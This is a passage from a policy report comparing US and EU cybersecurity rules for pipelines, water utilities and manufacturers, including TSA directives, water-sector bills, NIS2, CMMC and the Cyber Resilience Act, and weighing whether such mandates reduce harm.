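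Outsiders can't check much else either. TSA treats everything that companies submit as sensitive security information, a legal category that restricts who may see it, and says it will not publish any results. Each pipeline's weaknesses should stay secret, but TSA could publish totals, such as the share of companies whose segmentation failed at their first inspection and the share that had fixed it a year later. NERC at least says which of its standards companies break most often. Without similar information for pipelines, nobody outside the government can tell whether the directives have made the 100 companies harder to attack. An approved plan shows only that a company and TSA agree on what to do, and its schedule may run for years.

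The narrow coverage seems sensible for pipelines, because 100 companies carry most of the fuel. The other 2,100 or so operators have no duties under these directives, and many of them may share contractors, as small utilities do, so an attacker could disrupt several at once through one contractor. The model would be hard to copy in a sector without a few dominant operators, such as water. If each of the country's 150,000 water and wastewater providers had a yearly inspection by two people working 24 hours each, the government would need about 3,500 full-time inspectors.

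### The proposal for a permanent rule

Directives are emergency measures, and they are harder to justify as such after five years. TSA said in July 2022 that it would start a formal rulemaking, and it asked for early comments on 30 November 2022. According to Coyle (2026), who tracks security regulations on his blog, it planned to publish a proposal in May 2023. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) came out 18 months late, on 7 November 2024, and the public had until 5 February 2025 to comment.

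The rule would cover about 293 operators:

| Type of operator | Number | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | 115 | Full cybersecurity programme |
| Freight railroads | 73 | Full cybersecurity programme |
| Passenger railroads and public transport | 34 | Full cybersecurity programme |
| Long-distance buses | 71 | Report incidents |

Most of the programme would be familiar to pipeline companies, which would still need a TSA-approved implementation plan and a plan for assessing it every year. They would also have to compare their security annually with a target based on NIST's cybersecurity framework, and their assessors would have to be independent. Railroads already follow their own directives, so for the larger ones the rule would mostly make temporary duties permanent.

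TSA also used the proposal to ask the public questions, which it could not do before issuing a directive. It asked whether new software for critical systems should have to meet CISA's principles for secure design, whether the government should run background checks on cybersecurity coordinators, and how to avoid duplicating other agencies' rules.

TSA estimates the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. Spread over the 222 operators that would need a full programme, that is about $960,000 a year each, nearly 13 times the $75,000 of paperwork under the present pipeline directive. Railroads may need to do more than pipelines to comply, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference gives some idea of how much the paperwork estimate leaves out.

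In June 2026 the rule was still only a proposal. The Congressional Research Service thinks that President Trump's Executive Order 14192, which directs agencies to cut regulation, could delay it further and narrow its scope. In September, TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026) asked for renewed approval of the information collection under the temporary measures for rail and other surface transport. TSA would have little need for that approval if it expected the permanent rule to replace those measures soon. There is no sign that it had finished the rule by early December.

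The delay may suit an administration that dislikes new regulation but does not want to be blamed for another attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline. One agency and a board can renew a directive in about a month, while a final rule needs a cost analysis and answers to every significant public comment. But companies have to plan several years of work around an order that the government could drop at the next renewal.

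### Which directive applies in late 2026

The newest directive TSA lists in its protective series is Pipeline-2021-02F, which took effect on 3 May 2025, almost three months before its predecessor was due to expire. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a one-page summary, shows the same duties as before and says the directive applies to operators TSA notified before 26 July 2022. If it covers only those operators, a pipeline that has become critical since then would need a separate order.

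On the usual one-year schedule, 02F would have expired in early May 2026. TSA has not publicised a version G, but it may have extended the date, as the board had allowed it to do with the 2024 directives. The rules seem to have remained in force, since TSA asked in January 2026 for three more years of approval for the paperwork, and the Congressional Research Service described pipeline operators in June as still subject to the directives. A permanent rule would remove this uncertainty, and companies should not have to work out from a paperwork request whether a binding order has expired.

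Companies also complain about how the directives fit with other rules. At a GAO panel on overlapping regulation in July 2026, one or two participants from the energy sector named TSA's pipeline directives among the rules that make them report the same incident several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultant's account of the panel, points out that two electricity associations held the energy seats, so the panel is weak evidence of what pipeline companies think. Pipeline companies do face overlapping rules, however. TSA gives them 24 hours to report an incident to CISA, twice the 12 hours it allowed in 2021. A pipeline terminal at a port may also have to tell the Coast Guard's reporting centre "without delay", and a separate CISA rule, still unfinished in June, would set a 72-hour limit.

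In an earlier GAO report, from July 2025, some companies said that complying with cybersecurity rules took up to half of their staff's time. TSA's 800 hours can explain only a small part of that at a large company. If every agency accepted the same report, companies would save some of the remaining time, and operators would still have to keep a pipeline running when its office network fails.

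## The failed water mandate and the proposals to replace it

Congress lets TSA issue security orders to pipeline companies, but it has never given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a similar power over water utilities. In 2023 EPA tried to require cybersecurity checks under existing law. It withdrew the requirement seven months later, after three states and two trade associations challenged it in court. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a mandate to replace it.

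The structure of the sector explains much of this. GAO counts about 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), roughly 49,500 of the drinking water systems are community water systems, which serve the same residents all year. Of these, 81% serve 3,300 people or fewer and together supply only 7% of customers. Fewer than a tenth serve 10,000 people or more, but these supply 84% of customers.

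A regulator could therefore protect most customers by dealing with a few thousand utilities. But small utilities have political influence because there are so many of them, in almost every part of the country. Willson reports that lawmakers' reluctance to burden the smallest systems has blocked minimum standards for most of two decades. A bill in the 2009–10 Congress would have added specific standards to the drinking water law, but it never passed.

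### What the 2018 law requires

The main federal requirement comes from America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which applies to community water systems serving more than 3,300 people. Every five years, each system must assess the risks that attacks and natural hazards pose to its equipment, including its computers, and write an emergency response plan based on the results. It must certify to EPA that it has done both, but it does not have to submit the assessment.

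The law does not set a minimum level of security for plants. A utility could note that two of its wells have PLCs on the public internet, decide that the risk is acceptable and truthfully certify that it has assessed its risks. Plymouth, with 80,000 people, was large enough to be covered, but intruders still reached its PLCs in July 2026. Covered utilities serving fewer than 50,000 people had to renew their certificates by 30 June, less than four weeks before those attacks.

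EPA has taken few enforcement actions under these provisions. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 100 between 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 94 systems the law covers. Most of the systems EPA inspected towards the end of that period were breaking the rules.

EPA also has emergency authority to act when a contaminant presents an imminent and substantial danger, according to a memo by the House Subcommittee on Environment (2026). *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion piece by Franklin Kramer and two co-authors, argues that EPA can use this authority to deal with critical cybersecurity flaws in an emergency. The authority might justify an order to one utility whose chlorine pump an intruder can reach, but it would be a poor way to set a standard for thousands of utilities.

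### The attempt to use state inspections

In a memorandum on 3 March 2023, EPA told the states to check the security of a plant's OT during sanitary surveys. These are on-site inspections, normally every three years, in which state officials look at a system's water source, treatment, pumps and operation. According to JD Supra, utilities would have had to fix any weaknesses the surveys revealed.

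EPA argued that its memorandum added no new requirements. The existing rules already required surveys to cover equipment and operation, and a computer that runs a pump is part of both. EPA therefore called the memorandum an interpretation, which an agency can publish without the public comment that a new rule normally needs. Insurance Journal's *States Must Include Cybersecurity in Water System Audits, EPA Says* (2023) notes that this approach matched a White House strategy, published at about the same time, of using existing laws to require better security.

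Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri asked a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, to strike the memorandum down. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association joined them. They argued that EPA had skipped the required public process and that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not allow it to extend the surveys to cybersecurity. In July the court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case. EPA withdrew it on 11 October, citing the litigation as the reason in *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys*, and the court never ruled on whether the memorandum was lawful.

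EPA's reading of the rules was reasonable. An inspector who confirms that a chlorine pump works but ignores that anyone on the internet can switch it off has missed something that affects the water. The opponents' best argument is that Congress had already dealt directly with computer security in the 2018 law, which covered only larger systems and let them certify their own work. The memorandum would have covered thousands of systems that Congress left out and replaced self-certification with a state official's judgement.

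EPA has since moved closer to its opponents' view. After GAO recommended that EPA review its legal powers, EPA reported significant limits on what it can do under the drinking water and clean water laws. It also found that wastewater systems and small drinking water systems have no duty to assess their cyber risks. A second memorandum would be even harder to defend in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

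### Whether the inspections would have been affordable

Utilities would have had to pay for repairs, and states would have had to find people who could do the checks. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a commission that advised Congress on cyber defence, criticised the memorandum on the second point, telling Insurance Journal that state sanitary inspectors don't always know enough to audit a network. The memorandum let states use a process other than the survey, but they would still have had to find the expertise.

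A modest security check would not have needed many inspectors. If all of the nearly 144,000 systems under the Safe Drinking Water Act had been surveyed every three years, and the security questions had added four hours to each survey, the states would have needed about 192,000 extra hours a year, or roughly 92 full-time inspectors nationwide. The four-hour figure is a guess. In that time an inspector could ask who can log in from outside, look for modems in a few cabinets and try the default passwords, but could not audit a network.

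On that schedule, nearly every system would have had its first check by March 2026, four months before the July attacks. Some utilities would have missed modems they didn't know about, and some inspectors would not have opened the cabinets that held them. But the withdrawal probably took away the sector's best chance to find the modems before the attacks.

EPA had no replacement ready for the memorandum, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Withdraws Interpretive Memorandum on PWS Cybersecurity* (2023). The agency still encourages states to review public water systems' cybersecurity, but they can decline.

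### The Water Cyber Shield Act

In August 2026, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*. It would give EPA the explicit authority it lacked in 2023.

EPA would write baseline standards through an ordinary rulemaking, with public comment. It would have to work with CISA, NIST and an advisory committee that includes utilities of different sizes. Officials would then check the security of the OT at drinking water systems, and of any office computers connected to it, against the standards. They would inspect a sample of systems each year and could use the Safe Drinking Water Act's enforcement tools against those that failed to correct violations.

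Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people would also have to submit the cybersecurity part of their risk assessment during an evaluation, along with a schedule for the safeguards they plan to add. Officials could reject either document. This would end self-certification for the 2018 law's cybersecurity requirements.

EPA would enforce all this unless a state applied to take over. The state would have to show that its rules were at least as strict and that it had enough qualified staff, and EPA would have 180 days to decide. Letting states choose partly answers the complaint that the 2023 memorandum gave them a job they could not do. But EPA would have to find inspectors for every state that did not take over, and the three states that sued seem unlikely to apply.

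The bill sets no deadline for the baseline standards, although it would give EPA one year to write the rules for state enforcement and two years to choose measures of the sector's progress. Until EPA finished the standards, inspectors would have nothing to check a plant against. Adding a deadline would be sensible, because such rules can take years to write. TSA announced its permanent pipeline rule in 2022 and was still working on it in 2026.

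Schiff's bill also authorises $300 million a year for drinking water systems from 2027 to 2032, and his office's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) lists the same amount for wastewater. Split evenly, the drinking water money would come to about $2,080 a year for each regulated system, or $12,500 over six years. That is more than twice the estimated cost of securing the two wells described earlier. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the bill gives priority to the utilities with the greatest need.

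Some utilities worry about giving a government office information about their weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service warns that a central collection of assessments could itself become a target. The bill would let officials demand only the cybersecurity sections of the assessments, exempt those sections from public records laws and restrict who can see them. EPA would also publish results for the whole sector at least every four years, which is more than TSA does for pipelines.

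### A standards body run by the water industry

The water associations prefer a body modelled on NERC, the grid's industry-run standards organisation. Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, introduced *H.R. 2594* (2025) in April 2025 to create one, called the Water Risk and Resilience Organization. AWWA, which had helped to stop the 2023 memorandum, backed the bill within two weeks (AWWA (2025)) and recommended it to Congress again after the July attacks (AWWA (2026)). AWWA's members would evidently accept binding rules written by people who know water systems.

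The bill covers drinking water and wastewater systems serving at least 3,300 people. The new body would write the requirements and EPA would approve them. Every utility would attest each year that it complied, and the body or a contractor would assess it at least once every five years. Fines could reach $25,000 a day, compared with about $1.58 million under the grid standards. The lower fine would still deter a utility with three employees but might not deter one that serves a million people.

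The five-year assessments look feasible to staff. About 9,400 community drinking water systems are above the threshold, so the body would visit roughly 1,900 a year. If each visit took 48 hours, as TSA's pipeline inspections do, the body would need about 43 full-time inspectors, plus more for wastewater systems.

EPA would have less control over this body than FERC has over NERC. It would have to defer to the body's technical expertise and would have 90 days to return a draft with recommendations. If the body declined the recommendations and gave its reasons, EPA could only approve the draft or negotiate. EPA could order the body to propose a requirement on a subject such as internet-exposed PLCs, but it could not write one itself.

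A new body would also take time to set up. The grid's standards became mandatory three years after Congress passed the equivalent law, even though NERC already existed. At the same pace, a water law passed in 2027 would produce binding standards in about 2030.

The Congressional Research Service questions whether water systems are comparable to the grid. An attack on a transmission line can cut power in several states, while an attack on a water system normally affects only the local area. That weakens the case for a national body, but utilities in different states depend on the same PLC models and sometimes the same integrators. The July intruders reached systems in a dozen states without relying on connected pipes.

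### State rules and the New York case

States can regulate water utilities under their own laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 New York's health department proposed rules for community drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people. The 2018 federal law has the same threshold, but New York's rules would go further by requiring a cybersecurity programme, incident reporting and training for plant operators. Systems serving more than 50,000 people would also have to monitor their networks and name an executive responsible for security.

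New York's approach avoids the dispute that ended the EPA memorandum, which was over whether a federal agency was stretching an old law. It also puts stricter duties on the utilities that can best afford them. But if rules are left to the states, those most opposed to federal rules may adopt none of their own. Crawford's bill would leave states free to act, so a federal body would not have to replace New York's rules.

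Texas has chosen to help utilities rather than impose requirements on them. Kramer and his co-authors describe a pilot programme, run with the Trump administration and private security companies, that finds and fixes weaknesses at no cost to the utility. They call it well intentioned but doubt that it deals with the underlying causes.

### Money before mandates

Senator Capito's preference for resources over penalties matters a great deal, because she chairs the Senate committee that is handling Schiff's bill.

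Her own committee's approach is in the Senate's Water Resources Development Act, which would let utilities use several existing grant programmes for cybersecurity, including one for small and disadvantaged communities. It would also create a grant programme for wastewater security and help utilities join WaterISAC, the sector's service for sharing warnings. One of the programmes would get $25 million a year, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). That is about $500 for each community water system in the country. The bill sets no security standard, but it would require EPA to report on the sector's cybersecurity within three years.

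Capito is right that many utilities can't do the work alone, but Congress has often failed to fund the help it promised. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had never set aside money specifically for the cybersecurity assistance it authorised in 2018 or the advanced technology grants it added in 2021. It did fund a separate emergency programme, but that money went to the water crisis in Jackson, Mississippi, and to hurricane damage. According to GAO, the administration's 2027 budget request would also cut CISA's funding for infrastructure assessments and related security work to 58% of the 2026 level.

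Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, told Willson that the July intruders had exploited gaps in basic controls that people have known about for decades. A rule could at least make a council put repairing such familiar weaknesses on its agenda, whereas a grant does that only if somebody applies for it.

### What happens to very small systems

The proposals differ most in how they treat places like the example town of 3,000 people.

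| Proposal | Drinking water system serving 3,000 people | Wastewater system serving 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 law, now in force | Assessment is voluntary | No requirement |
| Water Cyber Shield Act | Must meet EPA's standards, which may be lighter for small systems | Exempt, with guidance and technical help |
| H.R. 2594 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Senate water resources bill | May apply for grants | May apply for grants |

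Exempting every community system that serves 3,300 people or fewer would leave out about 40,000 utilities and 23 million customers. Braham's utility, which lost control of its well and treatment plant in July, would be exempt. The exemption would save inspectors a lot of travel, but small utilities have the fewest people to notice an intruder.

Schiff's bill includes these towns and lets EPA set different standards for them according to their risk and capacity. For example, EPA could require a small system only to take its PLCs off the public internet and change the default passwords. If officials inspected a random 1% of all drinking water systems each year, a town could expect a visit once a century on average, and less often if they concentrated on larger plants. A light standard could still work if towns followed it without being inspected, or if integrators began to install equipment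 that met it by default. Neither Schiff's bill nor Crawford's puts any duty directly on integrators.

The Department of Agriculture's "circuit rider" programme sends travelling technicians to rural utilities, and another bill, the Cybersecurity for Rural Systems Act, would extend it to cover cybersecurity. A visit would suit a town with one operator better than a grant application would, because the technician could find the modem and help to replace it. AWWA supports both this bill and Crawford's. Kramer and his co-authors also favour stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones.

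### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The grant proposals had advanced furthest. Capito's committee approved the Senate's water resources bill unanimously in July, and the House passed its own version in September (Walton, 2026, *Federal Water Tap, September 21, 2026*). The House version is mostly about Army Corps of Engineers projects such as levees and dredging, and Willson (2026), in *Senate releases bipartisan water projects bill*, describes the Senate version as broader. The cybersecurity money therefore probably depends on how much of the Senate text survives negotiations. No final version appears to have become law by early December.

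Crawford's bill was still pending in August 2026, 16 months after he introduced it. The House had taken no action on his 2024 version, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). Schiff's spokesperson told Willson in August that Schiff might try to add his bill to a larger package before the end of the year, but did not name one. On 4 December three House Democrats introduced a companion bill, as Targeted News Service reported. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

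## Rules for manufacturers and for the makers of equipment

Bills on water utilities are pending in Congress, but no US agency has general authority over the cybersecurity of companies that make cars, pumps or furniture. Governments have reached factories in three other ways. The EU's NIS2 directive puts a general duty on larger companies in listed industries. The US Defense Department sets conditions for companies that want its contracts. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on whoever sells connected equipment, so it could also help a small town that buys a PLC.

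### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

In 2025, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) found intruders in its computer systems and turned the systems off, which stopped its factories from building cars for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents by their economic effect, estimated that the incident cost the UK £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. About 5,000 other organisations bore up to £950 million of that, or at most £190,000 each on average.

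That average combines parts makers that sell mostly to JLR with businesses that lost a few customers. The parts makers had no orders, and some also had to wait for money JLR already owed them because the shutdown had disrupted its invoicing. At the end of September, the British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion so that JLR could support its suppliers, which exposed taxpayers to possible losses as well.

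It is unclear whether any of the three basic controls would have kept the intruders out. The shutdown resembles Colonial Pipeline's in that trouble in office systems stopped the physical work. That dependence may be harder to remove in a car factory. A pipeline can run for a while on a copy of the day's schedule, but a car plant needs a constant stream of data about which parts go on which car.

British cybersecurity law didn't cover the factories of JLR, which suffered the most expensive cyberattack in the country's recent history. The 2018 regulations apply to energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. As introduced, the bill left out manufacturing, so it would not have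 regulated JLR either, although it would let ministers add sectors later.

### NIS2, a general duty on larger manufacturers

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies to 18 critical sectors, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). It covers manufacturers of medical devices, electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, cars and other vehicles, chemicals and food. It does not cover aluminium smelters, paper mills or furniture factories unless another of their activities brings them in. Most companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt.

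Article 21 of the directive requires ten kinds of measure, including asset management, backups, supply chain security and, "where appropriate", MFA. Segmentation appears only in the preamble, as an example of good practice. That qualifier on MFA lets a factory leave an old controller without it, but also lets a company argue against requiring it for remote logins, where there is no good technical excuse for omitting it.

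The supply chain requirement extends the directive to some smaller companies. A carmaker has to consider the security of its direct suppliers, so it may require MFA in its contract with a 30-person parts maker. An integrator with 50 or more employees that maintains customers' systems remotely may also fall under the directive as a managed service provider.

Most manufacturers belong to the directive's less strictly supervised category. Authorities normally act when they have evidence of a violation, so they may not inspect a factory until after an attack. The maximum fine must be at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. JLR's turnover was about £29 billion in the year before the attack, so 1.4% would be about £400 million. That is less than half of what the attack may have cost other organisations, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

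Managers may take the rules on liability more seriously. Company boards must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and each country must make it possible to hold board members liable if the company breaks the rules. A director who has approved a plan can't easily claim later that security was the IT department's responsibility.

JLR's car factory in Slovakia also stopped. Slovakia's NIS2 law had taken effect only months earlier, in January 2025, and gave companies time to comply, so the stoppage is weak evidence against NIS2. It does show a difficulty with national rules, since a Slovak regulator has little influence over computer systems that a company runs from Britain.

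NIS2 binds companies only through national laws, and those have come slowly. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass them, and the European Commission sent formal letters to 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. By May 2025, 19 still hadn't complied, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026). Germany's law took effect in December 2025. In mid-2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court and asked for daily penalties, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Spain had a draft law, which its government had approved in January 2025, and France had included the directive in a broader law on critical infrastructure that was still incomplete.

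A machinery maker with factories in Germany and France could therefore have binding duties in only one of them. The rules may also change before every country has adopted them. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments that it said would clarify the directive, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*.

### CMMC, a condition of defence contracts

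The US government can't order most manufacturers to use MFA, but it can refuse to buy from those that don't. The Defense Department depends on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sorts them by the information they hold into the three levels described in GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who was to check |
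|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of military parts | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

The 110 requirements come from a NIST standard and include MFA, an inventory of systems and a network boundary that blocks traffic unless a rule allows it. Defence contracts had already required them for years, and CMMC mainly added a requirement that contractors prove they meet them.

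Audits by the Defense Department's inspector general support requiring contractors to prove that they comply. *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (DoD OIG, 2023) summarises five audits of 29 contractors. Four of the audits found contractors that didn't enforce MFA or strong passwords, and four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix vulnerabilities. The audits also found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. The report doesn't give the share of contractors with each weakness, and the sample is very small, but all 29 had contracts that required these controls.

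Lying about compliance is also risky. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its security. Many contractors probably don't lie, though. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's private assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements. It admitted that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed. It explained that IT staff who report a gap to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own poor performance.

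The Cyber AB has an interest in outside assessment, but this admission is more believable because it is unflattering. The Cyber AB says about 2,000 contractors have earned Level 2 certificates from private assessors since early 2025. That figure doesn't show how many failed at first, or how many installed MFA only because an assessor was coming.

### Why the Pentagon stopped requiring outside assessments

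CMMC was to take effect in stages, with self-assessments beginning on 10 November 2025, private assessments a year later and government assessments in November 2027. The self-assessments began on schedule, but on 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended all the stages after the first. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), a law firm's summary, says officials had to remove the outside-assessment requirements even from active contracts. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements and, according to the department, confirm every year that they do.

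DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave two reasons for the halt. More than 100,000 companies would need outside assessments, but only about 100 firms could do them. Small and medium-sized businesses might also have to spend more than $7 billion a year.

The programme had too few assessors. If 100,000 companies each need an assessment every three years, assessors have to complete about 33,000 a year. The Cyber AB counts just over 1,100 certified assessors, and each assessment needs at least three of them, so there are enough for about 370 teams. Each team would have to finish an assessment every three working days, and every assessment covers 320 objectives. If an assessment takes a team two weeks, the programme needs about 4,000 assessors. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the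 end of 2028, when the original schedule ended. Its proposal to cut the minimum team from three to two would reduce the number needed to about 2,700.

The $7 billion is harder to interpret. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between about $4,000 and $118,000. Even if all 100,000 companies paid the highest price every three years, the total would be about $3.9 billion a year. Either assessments cost far more than the department expected, or much of the $7 billion is the cost of the security controls. Contractors had already promised to install those controls, so the suspension saves that money only if they break their promise.

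In response to the cost objection, the Cyber AB says that about 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses and have largely met the same requirements. This comparison is weak because a firm that assesses cybersecurity already employs people who understand it, and a machine shop with 20 workers may not. The Cyber AB's own experience is more useful. It had to hire an outside service provider, pay for a special government version of Microsoft's cloud and write a large number of documents, many of which it considered out of proportion to their security value. It suggests tax credits or grants, or letting small suppliers work inside a secure system that the government or a large contractor runs. The last idea would remove much of the work, because a company that never stores the drawings on its own computers has much less to protect.

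In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard. Contractors were divided. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause. Companies facing an expensive assessment had the most reason to respond, so the result is weak evidence about whether the assessments improved security. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October.

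### Factory equipment that CMMC leaves out

CMMC would have done little to prevent a shutdown like JLR's even without the suspension, because it is meant to keep military information secret. Level 2 requires a company to list any OT that handles sensitive information and explain how it manages the risk, but assessors don't test that equipment against the 110 requirements. Equipment that is separate from the sensitive information falls outside the assessment. A machine shop could isolate the computer that holds its military drawings and earn a certificate while still running its cooling system from a PLC on the public internet.

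The Cyber AB wants the department to add OT requirements to Level 2. During the pause, the department is using its own list of ten basic practices for IT and OT as a benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). This could improve security in factories if someone outside the company checks compliance, since a company assessing itself is likely to miss a modem it doesn't know it has.

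### The Cyber Resilience Act, a duty on whoever sells the equipment

NIS2 and CMMC leave buyers to secure their PLCs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, puts much of that duty on the manufacturer. It covers almost all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to industrial controllers.

Makers have to sell products that have no known exploitable flaws, have secure default settings and protect against unauthorised access. The Act doesn't mention default passwords, but a maker would struggle to justify a PLC that accepts the same factory password in every plant. A business that orders a tailor-made product can agree with the maker on different default settings, and some custom-built control panels may qualify for this exception.

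The maker must also fix flaws for a support period that reflects how long customers can expect to use the product. This must be at least five years, unless the product will wear out sooner. The preamble says that industrial control systems often stay in use for much longer, so five years is probably too short for most PLCs. Makers choose the period, though the authorities can challenge it, and must tell buyers when it ends. A utility could then plan a replacement years ahead instead of discovering after an attack that no patch exists.

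Since 11 September 2026, the Act as adopted has required makers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The checks required before sale depend on the type of product. Firewalls need an outside assessment. Makers of routers and modems can assess their own products if they follow recognised European standards, and makers of ordinary PLCs can always do so. The Commission originally proposed stricter treatment for industrial controllers, but the final text dropped it. CMMC's history is a reason to worry about relying on self-assessment here, although PLC makers have more engineers than a machine shop, and customers and researchers can take their products apart.

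The three laws treat the basic controls very differently:

| Control | NIS2 | CMMC Level 2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Where appropriate | Required for network logins and administrators | The product must control access, by a method the maker chooses |
| Asset inventory | Company must manage its assets | Company must list the systems in scope | Maker must list the software components in its product |
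| Segmentation | Recommended in the preamble | Required around sensitive information | Not covered |

### Why a product rule could help small operators most

Aliquippa's water authority lost control of a programmable logic controller (PLC) in 2023 partly because nobody had changed the default password. A rule for water utilities would have worked only if someone at Aliquippa had known about the password, understood the danger and changed it. If the PLC had been designed not to start until the installer set a new password, the authority's staff would not have needed to know about the danger.

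It is also cheaper for the maker to secure a PLC in the design than for integrators to secure each one by hand. In a hypothetical case, a maker spends $2 million on redesigning how a PLC handles passwords and sells 100,000 of them, which adds $20 to the cost of each. If an integrator instead spent an hour at $150 securing each one, the total would be $15 million, and some owners would never ask for the work. The maker's advantage grows with every unit it sells. The redesign also reaches small towns that no inspector visits, because they get the same PLC as cities.

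American towns could benefit from the European law without any action by Congress, because Siemens, Schneider and Rockwell sell in Europe and may prefer to make one version of each product. They could still ship weaker default settings to the United States, where some customers would complain about an extra login. Longer support will probably reach American customers more easily than stronger default settings, because a maker that has written a patch for its European customers has little reason to withhold it from others.

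The US has a narrower rule of this kind. Since 2023, makers of new connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components before selling the devices. Extending that approach to PLCs would be harder because no federal agency approves them before sale.

A plant can be insecure even if the products in it are secure. An integrator can still set up a well-designed modem so that anyone can reach the PLC behind it, and a password doesn't help much if every pumping station has the same one. The Act also doesn't affect whether a billing clerk's computer can connect to the control server.

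### Equipment already in service

The most serious objection to a product rule is that it applies first to new products. The Act's security requirements don't cover a unit that went on the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Makers can also keep supplying identical spare parts for older products, so an operator can repair an old PLC with an equally insecure part.

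Control equipment often lasts 15 years. If operators replace it at an even pace and every new unit complies, about 20% of equipment will meet the requirements by the end of 2030 and half by mid-2035. This will take longer outside the EU. Attackers may have a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027, before new PLCs have to comply.

The reporting duty partly answers this objection because it also covers products sold before 2027. A maker that learns of an exploited flaw in a ten-year-old PLC has to warn affected users as well as the authorities. But it doesn't have to write a patch for it, and it can only warn the owners it can find. Such warnings would also have done little against the July attacks, which mostly didn't depend on a flaw.

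Modems offer a quicker way to improve old plants, because they are cheaper and easier to replace than PLCs. If every modem on sale blocked incoming connections by default, an operator that replaced a broken one would also take the old PLC connected to it off the public internet, perhaps without ever knowing that the PLC had been exposed.

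## Whether mandates reduce harm and which design choices matter

A law that requires modems to block incoming connections protects a plant even if nobody there has heard of it. Most mandates work only if operators act, so their value depends on whether the operators they cover suffer less damage than they would have otherwise. Very little research measures this directly, and the closest comparison comes from the 2025 SANS survey.

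### Losses at regulated and unregulated sites

SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. Christopher, the survey report's author, attributes the difference to the discipline that rules impose. Companies under NERC CIP, TSA's directives or NIS2 have to name their critical systems, control access to them and let someone check that they have done so. This explanation is plausible because an intruder in a well-divided network may disable an office server instead of stopping production for a day.

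The sample is small, though. About 71 of some 330 respondents (21.5%) reported an incident. If regulated sites were as common among those 71 as among all respondents, about 41 had a regulated site and 30 did not. If 6 of the 41 and 9 of the 30 had lost money, the regulated group's rate would be about half the other's, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

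Size could also explain the result. NERC's impact ratings and TSA's list of critical pipelines single out the largest operators, which are more likely to have spare equipment and night staff. The industries also differ, since a factory loses revenue for every hour it stands still, while a power company can often reroute electricity. Finally, respondents reported their own losses, and those at companies that could be fined may have been cautious in describing them.

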